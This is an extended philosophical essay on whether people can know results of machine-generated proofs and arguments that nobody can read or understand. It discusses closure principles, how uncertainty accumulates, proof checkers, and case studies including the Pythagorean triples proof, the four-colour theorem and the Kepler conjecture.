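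The answer is somewhat persuasive. It lets people rely on experts, as Hardwig does, but only if that reliance leads to someone who could understand the proof. It also fits the way mathematicians treat the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof takes up some ten thousand journal pages by about a hundred authors. No one person has read it all, but Gamburd says that each part has someone who understands it, and that mathematicians have spent thirty years rewriting the proof so that one person might understand the whole.

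Still, the difference between an unread proof and an unreadable one looks like a difference of degree, at least as far as checking is concerned. Suppose that a reader spends ten seconds on each line of a formal proof and works eight hours a day for 250 days a year. She would need about ten months for the 616,000 lines of the Navier–Stokes certificate. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, report a much longer example. According to them, Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, in some seventeen million lines of Lean. That would take our reader about 24 years. A computer proof from 2016 that Gamburd mentions fills almost 200 terabytes, and at 25 characters a second she would need more than a million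 years. (Gamburd calls this one a pure certificate, so his first premise had exceptions before 2026.)

Reading doesn't suddenly become impossible at any point in this series. A thousand readers could also share the seventeen million lines and check every step in six working days. But each would have read only 17,000 lines, and they might be no closer to understanding why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. If a promissory note is only a promise that people could check the proof, people can redeem far more of these notes than Gamburd suggests, so he must mean a promise that somebody could understand it.

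Some short theorems have no short proof. Suppose a formula gave the maximum length of the shortest proof for any provable statement of a given length. A computer could then decide whether a statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for a system that includes ordinary arithmetic. So there is no such formula, and some theorems that fit on a page must have shortest proofs too long for anyone to read. These theorems may differ in kind from those whose only known proof happens to be long, because they have no shorter proof in the same system, although adding new axioms might shorten their proofs too.

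People can rarely tell which kind of theorem they have. A machine's first proof may just be clumsy. Gamburd reports that Timothy Gowers considers the machines' write-ups badly written rather than unreadable. A new concept can also make a proof much easier to follow. Venkatesh quotes the topologist Friedhelm Waldhausen, who defended the abstract language of one of his papers by inviting readers to translate a proof out of that language and then try to communicate it to someone else. By the same reasoning, a proof that looks unreadable today may only lack the right language. Calling a proof unreadable is in practice a prediction that readers will fail to understand it, and that prediction may be wrong.

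This makes Gamburd's distinction a poor test of knowledge. Suppose a proof checker has accepted proofs of two theorems, and the proofs are equally long and nobody can follow either. In 2090 a mathematician will find a simple explanation of the first theorem, but nobody will ever explain the second. People today have equally good evidence for both, so it would be odd to say that they know only the first because of something that will happen in 2090. The distinction matters a great deal to what people can hope to learn from the proofs, but it does not seem to affect whether they now know that the theorems are true.

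### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Philosophers disagree about how understanding is related to knowledge. Someone might learn the history of a war from an accurate book that she picked by luck from a shelf of unreliable ones. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), argues that such luck can prevent knowledge without preventing understanding, since she may still grasp how the events fit together, and understanding would then be a separate good from knowledge. Stephen Grimm, in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (2006), answers that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can undermine it in the same way.

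Neither view implies that knowledge requires understanding. People may have knowledge without understanding if the two are separate goods, and if understanding is one kind of knowledge, they may still have another kind. Doctors had known for some seventy years that aspirin relieves pain when the pharmacologist John Vane explained how in 1971. It would be strange to say that they didn't know about the effect until someone understood it.

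A defender of the stronger view could reply that mathematics is different from medicine. Doctors learned about aspirin from their patients, while mathematicians have traditionally believed a theorem because they understood its proof. But even a traditional proof does not guarantee understanding. The student who checked OTTER's thirty lines had a proof and knew the theorem without understanding why it was true.

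Grimm's view partly explains how a result can be "not yet" knowledge. If understanding is knowledge of why something is true, then when nobody understands a theorem, people know *that* it is true but not *why*. Hadari and Koberda make nearly the same distinction. For them, mathematical knowledge consists of the results available to the community, together with the arguments and evidence for them, while understanding is a grasp of how ideas depend on each other that is clear enough for people to question them. They say that once two Lean organisations had certified that Alpöge's formal proof established the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians could give a public account of their grounds for accepting the hypothesis. Explaining why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else they might lead was a further task.

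The missing knowledge can matter in practice. Someone who sees why a theorem is true can often tell whether it would still hold if its assumptions changed, and may notice if the formal statement omits one. The economist Campante asks what use knowledge is if people cannot understand it well enough to apply it. He considers the reply that people may not need to understand something if they can tell that it works, and accepts that tests can sometimes replace understanding. A programmer can use a proven sorting method without following the proof, but she will need to understand more to adapt the method to a case the theorem does not cover.

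### When nobody understands the statement

So far, people have understood what the theorem says but not why it is true. "A result nobody understands" could also mean a result whose *statement* nobody understands, and the case against calling it knowledge is then much stronger.

This could happen if machines came to reason with concepts that do not suit human minds. Venkatesh compares how he and AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, solved the same problem, which was to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. (Only a = b = 1 works.) Out of habit, Venkatesh used remainders after division by a prime number, because division and logarithms then behave much as they do in school algebra. AlphaProof used remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime. This in effect handles all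 the prime factors of ab + 1 at once, but some of the familiar algebra no longer works.

A trained number theorist can easily translate between the two approaches. Translation might be much harder if a machine introduced a thousand definitions of its own, each depending on earlier ones, and then proved a theorem about the last of them. One could in principle replace each defined term with its definition until only familiar terms were left, but the resulting statement might be millions of lines long. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that language models will radically change the practice of mathematics. A mathematics whose concepts people could not learn would be an extreme example of such a change.

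Mathematicians could still run the checker on the theorem for the thousandth definition and see that it accepts the proof. Like Hardwig's man who has heard about quarks, they would know that a string of symbols followed from the axioms, but they could not say what the theorem was about.

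## Whether certainty survives a long list of premises

Suppose a machine derives a conclusion from forty thousand premises, and a scientist understands the conclusion and the reasoning. She has looked into every premise and has good reason to believe each one. She may still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because a tiny chance of error in each premise can add up to a large chance that at least one is false. Sceptics about long arguments infer that nobody can know a conclusion that needs so many premises, however good the evidence for each. They can allow that people know many things individually, while denying that people know all these things together or know what follows only from all of them together.

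### How uncertainty adds up

Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences*, define the *uncertainty* of a statement as the probability that it is false. They then state a theorem that goes back to work by Adams and Patrick Suppes in the 1960s. The uncertainty of the conclusion of a valid argument is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

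u(conclusion) ≤ u(premise 1) + u(premise 2) + … + u(premise n)

A valid argument cannot have a false conclusion unless at least one premise is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That, in turn, is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. If the storekeeper, the factory worker and the toxicologist in the cough syrup case each have a 98 per cent chance of being right, the probability that the syrup in the clinic is dangerous is at least 94 per cent, whether or not their errors are connected.

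If a thousand premises each have a probability of 0.999, their uncertainties add up to 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 1, which is true of any statement. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. This probability drops below one half at the 693rd premise, and with forty thousand premises it is about four in a billion billion.

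If the premises are not independent, their individual probabilities do not determine how likely they are to all be true. Schechter's *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* describes a raffle with a thousand tickets, one of which will win. For each ticket, the statement that it will lose has a probability of 0.999, but the thousand statements cannot all be true. Suppose instead that someone copied a thousand statements from a single record that is either entirely right, with a probability of 0.999, or entirely wrong. Then the probability that they are all true is also 0.999. So sceptics have to say how errors in the premises are related, as well as how many premises there are.

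The probability that all the premises are true is 0.37, but the conclusion may be more probable, since it can be true for some other reason. Adams and Levine also point out that a conclusion can become very uncertain in this way only if it depends on many premises. If ten of the thousand are enough to prove it, its uncertainty is at most 1 per cent, however uncertain the other 990 are. A machine may well list more premises than it needs.

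### The author who expects mistakes

Sceptics can appeal to a familiar experience as well as to arithmetic. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagines an author who has written a long book and has good grounds for every statement in it. She has found errors in each of the many such books she wrote before, so she says in the preface that this one no doubt contains errors too. Her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, the preface is wrong. Yet she seems reasonable, and it would be strange to tell her to give up either the preface or any particular statement for which she has excellent evidence.

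One natural response is that she may believe each statement but not their conjunction, the single long statement that they are all true. Nearly half a century later, Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, calls conjunction a "lossy" rule for uncertain reasoning. He also accepts that keeping an inconsistent set of beliefs can be rational, and looks for criteria to decide when it is.

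Hong (2023), in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, uses a version of the story to examine whether Makinson's author has knowledge as well as reasonable beliefs. Xin writes down a large number of things she takes herself to know, such as that there is a dog in her backyard and that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. She expects the list to contain several errors, but God tells her that it contains exactly one. If Xin knew all the true statements on the list, she could now deduce that the remaining one was false. But she has no idea which one it is. So if deduction from known premises always gives knowledge, there is at least one true statement on the list that Xin does not know, even if she has ideal evidence for it.

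Hong thinks it is implausible that Xin knew all the true statements until God's news destroyed some of her knowledge, because learning that there is only one error should make her more confident of each statement. He concludes that she never knew them all, and that the rest of us, who are much like Xin, do not know a lot either. He softens this by arguing that the meaning of "know" shifts with the question under discussion. For each true statement, there is a conversation in which one could correctly say that Xin knows it, but there is none in which one could correctly say that she knows them all.

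The softened view does little to help the scientist with forty thousand premises. If someone asks her about any one of them, she may be right to say that she knows it, but the machine's argument uses all of them at once.

### Whether deduction always extends knowledge

Hong's argument relies on a principle called *multi-premise closure*. As Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) formulates it in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, a person knows a conclusion if she knows each of several premises and comes to believe the conclusion solely by competently deducing it from them, while still knowing them all. *Single-premise closure* is the same principle for deductions from one premise.

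Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the strongest argument against multi-premise closure has three assumptions. The first is that people can know things that have a small chance of being false. She knows, for example, that her pen will land on the table if she drops it, although physics allows a minute chance that it will pass straight through. The second is that a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. The third is that a belief is true only by luck if it had a high chance of being false. Someone may know each of many independent predictions like the one about the pen, but with enough of them, the conjunction has a high chance of being false. If they believe the conjunction and it turns out to be true, they are right only by luck and so did not know it.

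Sharon and Spectre, in *Epistemic Closure Under Deductive Inference*, show that we would lose a great deal by giving up multi-premise closure. *Modus ponens* lets us infer q from p and "if p, then q", and hardly anyone doubts that we can gain knowledge by using it. Suppose someone knows p and knows q. She also knows, by logic alone, that if p is true, then if q is true, both are. Using modus ponens once, she learns that if q is true, both are. Using it again, she learns that both are true. She can add r in the same way, then s, and continue until she has conjoined everything she knows. So if modus ponens always gives knowledge when its premises are known, she can know a conjunction of any number of the things she knows.

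Sharon and Spectre think this leaves two unattractive options. The first is to say that deduction is guaranteed to preserve knowledge only when it starts from a single premise, but most interesting inferences, in science and in daily life, combine several things we know. The second is to say that knowledge leaves no room for uncertainty, so there is none to add up across premises.

Timothy Williamson takes the second option in *Probability and Danger* (2009). He regards deduction as a way of extending our knowledge, and says that this is the main role of mathematics in science. In his view, knowing something requires being *safe* from error, which is not a matter of probability. A belief is safe if it is true in every possible situation that is sufficiently close to the actual one. If each belief in a set is true in all the close situations, so is their conjunction, whether there are a thousand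 beliefs or a million. Williamson accepts that in extreme cases people therefore know things that are objectively improbable. Schechter quotes his answer to the preface paradox, which is that if the author does know each statement in her book, she also knows the conjunction, but she does not know that she knows it, because her evidence makes it very improbable that she knows every statement.

Sharon and Spectre object that this gives people conflicting guidance. Suppose that a hospital should use a new treatment if a thousand statements are all true, and should not use it otherwise. On Williamson's view, the doctors may know that all thousand are true and also know that the chance of all of them being true is low. They could act on the first and use the treatment, or act on the second and refuse. Learning anything more about their own knowledge would not tell them which to do.

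Philosophers disagree about whether risks accumulate. On the *normic* theory, the size of a risk depends on how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for the bad outcome to occur. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, defends this theory against critics who say it fails to account for how risks accumulate.

For someone deciding whether to rely on a machine, though, the probabilities seem to matter most. Suppose she accepts a thousand unrelated conclusions, each true only if all of its thousand independent premises are true, and each premise has a probability of 0.999. She will be wrong about 630 times. Williamson could say that she knew the other 370 or so, but she would have had no way to tell which. So his defence may justify calling some long conjunctions "knowledge" without giving anyone a reason to act on them.

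### Mistakes in the reasoning itself

So far we have considered only the risk that a premise is false. In mathematics the premises may be as certain as anything is, but someone can still make a mistake in reasoning from them. Lasonen-Aarnio calls this *deductive* risk and argues that it threatens single-premise closure too.

Her example is a basketball player who has to say which one-centimetre interval her height will be in a week from now. She believes that she will be about 175.9 centimetres tall, and infers that her height will be between 175 and 176. But she has taken a hormone that has a 10 per cent chance of making her grow by at least a centimetre, and there is an independent 10 per cent chance that she will slip up and infer the wrong interval. Lasonen-Aarnio supposes, for the sake of argument, that a belief can be knowledge only if the player would avoid error in at least 90 per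 cent of similar cases. The cases divide up as follows:

| | Premise true | Premise false |
|---|---|---|
| Good inference | 81% | 9% |
| Bad inference | 9% | 1% |

The premise and the inference each pass the 90 per cent test. But the player ends up with a false belief in at least 18 per cent of cases, so her conclusion fails the test, even though she used only one premise. Lasonen-Aarnio adds that the problem can arise even when the premise is not in doubt. Someone might start from a mathematical truth and make a long series of deductions, each with a slight chance of a mistake. Even if she makes no mistake, she was likely to make one, and it seems wrong to say that she knows the result.

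Martin Smith, who defends the normic theory, replied in *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* (2013) that this argument confuses two kinds of risk. The *unconditional* risk is the probability that a person's reasoning will lead her to some false belief. The *conditional* risk is the probability that her reasoning leads her to a false belief, given that it leads her to the particular belief she reaches. The basketball player arrives at the interval from 175 to 176 in 90 of 100 cases, and in 81 of those 90 she is right. When she slips up, she believes something else. Her conditional risk is therefore 10 per cent, the same as the risk already in the premise. Smith thinks that only the conditional risk can prevent knowledge, and a valid deduction from one premise never increases it.

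*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* supports him with the story of Beth, an excellent logician. A jealous rival has a chip put in her brain that has a 90 per cent chance of spoiling any deduction she attempts. One morning the chip happens not to switch on, and Beth reasons as well as ever. She does seem to know her conclusion. She was lucky to reason well, but an employee who happens to overhear his boss planning to fire him is lucky too, and he certainly knows he is going to be fired.

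This seems right about Beth. But suppose a colleague knows about the chip and sees only the last line of her deduction. If he can't follow the deduction, he shouldn't believe the conclusion, because the chip was probably on. Her conclusion could not be false if it followed from her premise, but he doesn't know whether it did. Someone who reads a machine's conclusion without following the argument is in the colleague's position.

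Schechter's argument suits the colleague better because it concerns how confident a person should be, not the objective chance of error. He imagines someone who makes a very long series of simple deductions, each from the last, and gets every one right. Given what she knows about herself, she should think it likely that she has made a mistake somewhere. So she should not be confident of the final conclusion, even though she has no special reason to doubt any one step. Schechter traces the thought to David Hume, who wrote that even in the sciences of proof "all knowledge degenerates into probability", because we know that our faculties are fallible. He also borrows Adam Elga's example of a pilot who has to calculate which way to turn and learns that she is flying high enough to suffer from a lack of oxygen, which muddles people's reasoning without their noticing. Even if her calculation is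 correct, she should not have much confidence in it.

*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* instead attributes Sue's uncertainty after the long series to fading memory. If she makes one deduction every ten years, she will have forgotten most of the details of each before she makes the next. She loses her justification between the deductions, not by making them, and the same may happen on a smaller scale when they are a second apart. The paper grants that it is unclear what to think about someone with a perfect memory. A computer's memory is much closer to perfect than Sue's, but people have another reason to doubt its reasoning, because they know programs contain errors.

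### A million steps and one checker

The theorem about uncertainty applies to steps as well as premises. If a mistake in any step would spoil a proof, the probability that the proof is spoiled is at most the sum of the probabilities of a mistake in each step. To keep this sum below 1 per cent in a proof of a million steps, the average probability of a mistake per step must be below 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million.

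No human reader could come close to this standard. An unusually careful reader who made one mistake in every ten thousand steps would still make about a hundred mistakes in a million steps. She also could not find out whether she had met the standard, because a test of a hundred million steps, at ten seconds each, would take her nearly 140 years of full-time work.

A proof checker doesn't have to meet this standard separately for each step, because it applies the same few rules to every step, using the same code. If that code is correct, it checks all million steps correctly. A flaw in the code may make the checker accept the same kind of bad step wherever it occurs, so its mistakes are highly dependent on one another, unlike those of a tired reader, which happen for unrelated reasons.

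We can therefore treat the correctness of the checker as one more premise and count its uncertainty once. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the code contains a flaw that could let a bad step through. A longer proof is more likely to trigger such a flaw, but however long it is, the risk from this source cannot exceed one in a thousand. Random hardware faults do become more likely the longer the computer runs. But the same fault is very unlikely to happen twice, so people can guard against it by running the check again on another machine.

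Running the check again won't catch a flaw in the checker's code, because the flaw will produce the same wrong verdict every time. The flaw could also affect other theorems the checker has accepted. A second checker, written from scratch by other people, would help much more. If each checker has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly accepting a given proof, and their failures are independent, the chance that both will do so is one in a million. That figure is probably too optimistic, because different programmers often make similar mistakes.

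A formal proof may cite forty thousand earlier theorems, but these do not add forty thousand separate risks of error if the shared checker has verified them all from a handful of axioms. Proofs in ordinary mathematics lack this protection. If a proof needs forty theorems from journals, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is wrong.

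### When more premises make a conclusion more certain

In a cumulative argument, an additional premise usually makes the conclusion more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of someone who sees a thousand swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white.

The way support accumulates is easiest to see in *odds*, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem implies that a new finding multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a hypothesis starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, and a machine identifies ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the odds about even. None of the findings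 would have persuaded anyone on its own. If one of them turns out to be worthless, the probability of the hypothesis falls from about 51 per cent to 34 per cent. Ten more such findings, added to the original ten, would bring the odds to more than 1,000 to 1 in favour.

This all depends on the findings being independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one finding would not help us predict the others. If all ten findings come from the same set of patients, described in ten papers, they may be no stronger evidence than one finding. The odds would then be 2 to 1,000, and a machine that counted all ten separately would overstate them by a factor of 512. If the findings came from five sources, two from each, the odds would be 32 to 1,000, a probability of about 3 per cent.

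Even a small chance of a common source of error can do most of this damage. Suppose that each of ten trials has an 80 per cent chance of a positive result if a drug works, and a 40 per cent chance if it does not. All ten are positive. If the trials are independent, these results multiply the odds that the drug works by 1,024. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that all ten used the same faulty questionnaire, which gives a positive result whether the drug works or not. The probability of ten positive results is then about 0.116 if the drug works and 0.0101 if it does not, so the results multiply the odds by less than 12. If the odds started at 1 to 1,000, the probability that the drug works is now only about 1 per cent. More trials of the same kind would not fix this. Twenty positive results out of twenty would only about double the original odds, because a drug that works 80 per cent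 of the time should have failed in a few of the trials, so a perfect record suggests that the questionnaire is faulty.

So a common source can make a long proof safer and a cumulative argument weaker. If a single checker verifies every step of a proof, only the checker has to be right. A cumulative argument is strong because many separate pieces of evidence would all have to be wrong for it to fail. A machine that collects findings from a million papers can easily miss that two of them share their data, and if it misses this often enough, it will assign the most confidence to whatever people have repeated most.

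### Which machine arguments are in danger

Sceptics are therefore wrong if they think the number of premises is what matters. Five independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, have a 0.59 probability of all being true, slightly lower than for five hundred independent premises with a probability of 0.999 each. Lasonen-Aarnio suggests revising the closure principles so that deduction gives knowledge only if the combined risk from the premises and the reasoning is small enough. That seems right for machine reasoning. On this view, people can know the conclusion of an argument with a million steps if the total risk is tiny, but good evidence for each premise of a five-premise argument isn't enough for them to know its conclusion.

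By this standard, the sceptical argument is not much of a threat to formal proofs in mathematics. The main risks there are a flaw in the checker and a formal statement that does not mean what people think it means, and neither risk grows in proportion to the number of steps. The argument is a much greater threat to reasoning that a machine writes in ordinary prose. If no program can check the steps and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being correct, the probability that a hundred steps are all correct is about 0.37.

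Arguments that need many separate facts about the world are the most at risk from false premises. The conclusion that no extra train can run from Hamburg to Munich may depend on five thousand timetable entries. If each entry has an independent chance of one in ten thousand of being wrong, the probability that all of them are correct is only about 0.61. A proof checker would not help, because it does not test the entries. It also would not help with a medical hypothesis that needs all of a dozen published findings to be true, when other researchers may have failed to reproduce some of them.

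People can ask the machine which premises an argument needs and check the most doubtful ones first, rather than give up on the argument. They can also ask for a second argument that shares no premises with the first. If each argument has a 60 per cent chance that all its premises are true, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 84 per cent. But someone would first have to check that the two arguments did not get their facts from the same source.

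## Computer proofs that check every case

Try to colour the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no two different numbers have the same colour as their sum. If 1 and 2 are red, for example, 3 has to be blue. It is easy to do this for the numbers from 1 to 8, by making 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the rest blue, but it is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 9. There are 512 ways to colour nine numbers, and nobody needs to try them all. We can suppose that 1 is red, since swapping the two colours throughout makes no difference. Then four cases cover everything:

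| Case (1 is red) | What follows | Clash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 red, 4 red | 3, 5 and 6 are blue, so 8 and 9 are red | 1 + 8 = 9, all red |
| 2 red, 4 blue | 3 is blue, so 7 is red, so 5 and 9 are blue | 4 + 5 = 9, all blue |
| 2 blue, 3 red | 4 is blue, so 6 is red, so 5 and 7 are blue | 2 + 5 = 7, all blue |
| 2 blue, 3 blue | 5 is red, so 4 and 6 are blue | 2 + 4 = 6, all blue |

Each row refutes one case. The proof requires all four rows, and the cases must cover every possibility, which they obviously do here because every number is either red or blue. Computers have settled famous problems in the same way, with far more cases than anyone could write down.

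### Colouring 7,825 numbers

A *Pythagorean triple* consists of three whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is a single colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. A computer can check a successful colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Showing that none exists for 7,825 requires ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

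Heule and his colleagues began by simplifying the problem. If a number belongs to only one triple, we can choose its colour last to keep that triple from being all one colour. They repeatedly dropped such triples until about 7,300 were left. They also fixed the colour of 2,520, which belongs to more triples than any other number, as we fixed the colour of 1.

A program then split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers, and split those into billions of smaller ones. A second program searched each small case until it reached a contradiction. This took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processors. The amount of work depends heavily on which numbers the program splits on. In the table, splitting on 3 when 2 was red would have been useless, because 3 then had to be blue. The estimate was 300,000 processor-hours before the researchers adjusted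 the program's rules for choosing numbers.

The programs recorded their reasoning in a proof of almost 200 terabytes. Another program checked the proof and checked that the million cases left nothing out. The proof still took up 14 terabytes after compression, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file listing the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a separate check of all million cases, which used a formally verified checker and took 2,608 processor-days. These checks establish the theorem only if the logical formula given to the computer correctly expresses the problem about triples. A person can check that, because the program that Heule and colleagues used to write the formula has only nineteen lines.

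The rest of the proof is beyond any reader. Heule and colleagues say that proofs of this kind are, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They did discover how the colouring finally fails. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every successful colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. But

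5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

so 7,825 cannot have either colour. This is as easy to follow as a row of the table. It does not explain why the four smaller numbers must have those colours, and for that we still have only the computer's search.

This problem was beyond people in three of the ways distinguished at the start: there was too much to search, there were thousands of triples to hold in mind, and the proof had too many steps. The individual steps are familiar. In most of them, two numbers in a triple are red, so the third must be blue. A proof can therefore be impossible for people to take in even if it contains no difficult ideas. Heule and his colleagues leave open whether there is a proof that people could read.

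*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that computers generated almost all of this proof, and lists later results of the same kind. One settles how many points in the plane are needed to guarantee that six of them form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Yu and Jia mention a two-petabyte proof, ten times as large as the one about triples. It solves a problem about sums like ours, but with five colours.

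### From infinitely many maps to a finite list

There are infinitely many maps, unlike colourings of the numbers up to 7,825, so no program could check that four colours are enough for each map. Mathematicians instead suppose that some map needs five colours and consider one with the fewest regions, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. They then try to show that this *smallest counterexample* cannot exist.

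Suppose the smallest map that needs more than four colours had a region with three neighbours. Merging that region into a neighbour gives a smaller map, which we can colour with four colours. When we put the region back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so the fourth is free. Four colours are then enough for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that it needs more.

A region with four neighbours takes a little more work, because the neighbours may use all four colours. Suppose the northern neighbour is red, the eastern blue, the southern green and the western yellow. Starting from the northern neighbour, one can collect every region reachable through red and green regions alone. If the southern neighbour is not in this collection, swapping red and green throughout it turns the northern neighbour green and frees red for the middle region. If the southern neighbour is in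 the collection, the red and green regions form a barrier between east and west, so swapping blue and yellow on the eastern side frees blue without affecting the western neighbour.

To prove the four-colour theorem, one only needs to consider maps where three borders meet at every corner. Regions in such a map have slightly fewer than six neighbours on average, so at least one region has five or fewer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he could handle a region with five neighbours by making two colour swaps, which would have completed the proof. Eleven years later Percy Heawood noticed that the first swap can spoil the second.

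Mathematicians eventually solved the problem by looking at larger groups of regions. A *configuration* is a group of neighbouring regions in a specified arrangement, and it is *reducible* if a smallest counterexample could not contain it. A region with three neighbours is a reducible configuration, and so is a region with four. A list of configurations is *unavoidable* if every smallest counterexample would contain at least one of them. If every configuration on an unavoidable list is reducible, there is no smallest counterexample, and four colours are always enough.

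Appel and Haken's 1976 list had nearly 2,000 configurations. To show that one is reducible, a program goes through the possible colourings of the ring of regions around it and checks whether swaps can always turn each colouring into one that extends to the regions inside. Gonthier writes in *Formal Proof* that a ring of fourteen regions requires checking about 20 million cases.

A different argument shows that the list is unavoidable. Each region gets a score of six minus its number of neighbours, and the scores over the whole map add up to twelve. Regions then pass parts of their scores to their neighbours according to fixed rules. The total is still twelve, so at least one region must end up with a positive score. The proof then only has to show that a configuration from the list lies near any such region. Appel and Haken did much of this work by hand, in about 10,000 cases. According to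 Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, people found several small errors in this part of the proof, so checking only the computer's work would have missed them.

Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996), in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, announced a simpler proof, which needs only 633 configurations and uses computers for both parts. To rule out programming mistakes, Gonthier set out to prove their programs correct, and in 2000 he succeeded with part of the code. He then had to check whether he had proved the right property of it, and concluded that he would have to formalise the whole theorem.

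Gonthier finished his formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, using a proof checker named Coq. He proved that a certain program accepts a configuration only if it is reducible, and then had Coq run the program, so Coq did not have to write out 20 million cases as separate logical steps. The formal proof has about 60,000 lines, but a reader needs to examine only about 230 of them to see that it proves the theorem. He reports that the reducibility part took a few months of part-time work, while the basic theory of maps took a few years. An argument that relies on pictures is much harder to formalise than one that consists of many similar calculations.

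Every known correct proof of the four colour theorem uses a computer. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, use more than 8,200 configurations so that they can find many in the same map and colour large maps faster. They built their list by running a program that reported places where no configuration on the list occurred, and adding configurations until it reported none. Nobody needs to look at the configurations, but the researchers intend people to read and verify the rest of the proof, including the code. They say they used a computer wherever the code was easier to understand than the same cases worked out by hand.

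People understand the four-colour proof better than the proof about triples. A mathematician can explain why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would settle the question. But this doesn't explain why such a list should exist, and the evidence that one does is that the programs found it. Computers supplied most of the steps and, in the later proofs, did much of the search for the lists.

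### Packing balls

Greengrocers often stack oranges in a pyramid, with each orange resting in the hollow between those below. This fills about 74 per cent of the space, and in 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser. The problem looks even less suited to checking every case than the one about maps. A ball can move by any distance, however small, so even a few balls have infinitely many arrangements.

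In the 1950s László Fejes Tóth worked out a strategy for proving the conjecture, and he later suggested using computers. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, explain a revised version, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Take balls of radius 1 and choose one of them. Give every other ball a score of 1 if it touches the chosen ball, falling steadily to 0 if their centres are 2.52 apart. If some arrangement were denser than the greengrocer's, there would have to be a small cluster of balls around a central one with a total score above 12. (In the greengrocer's stack, each ball touches exactly twelve others.)
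2. Any such cluster would give rise to a network of points and lines that meets certain restrictions. A computer search produces a list of 18,762 networks that includes every possible one.
3. For each network, the distances and angles in the cluster would have to satisfy a set of inequalities. A computer shows that they cannot.

Hales and colleagues illustrate the last step with an example. Suppose that x is at least 2 and x + x² is at most 3. They replace x² with y and keep only the fact that y is at least 4. Then x + y must be at most 3, which is impossible. The proof simplifies complicated expressions in the same way and shows that 43,078 systems of the resulting inequalities have no solution. Another part of the proof requires more than 23,000 inequalities to hold over whole ranges of values. The computer divides each range into intervals and calculates limits that hold throughout each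 interval, so a finite number of calculations covers infinitely many values.

The referees for the 1998 proof could not check all this. They examined many individual claims, found them essentially correct every time, and became strongly convinced that the approach was right. But one account that Hales and colleagues quote says the proof was "hard for humans to check every step reliably". It appeared in full only in 2006, and the referees had not completely certified it.

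Their caution was reasonable. If two out of 23,000 inequalities were false, someone who checked a thousand at random would miss both more than 90% of the time. Yu and Jia make a similar point about the proof for Pythagorean triples, where even billions of samples would cover a negligible part of the whole. Checking samples from a list also cannot reveal a case missing from it.

In 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. An international team completed it in 2014 using two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle. Verifying the 23,000 inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, and a second run on different machines gave identical results. The team corrected hundreds of small errors in the original text and incorporated a correction to a more serious error in its hardest part. They also found a mistake in the program that listed the networks. It had not affected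 the 1998 proof, but it had caused an early draft of the revised version to miss two networks.

None of these errors was fatal, so the referees had been right about the approach. But Hales and colleagues formalised the revised proof, so they do not claim to have shown that the original was free of errors. They think any remaining mistake is most likely to be in a single statement that they translated by hand from Isabelle to HOL Light.

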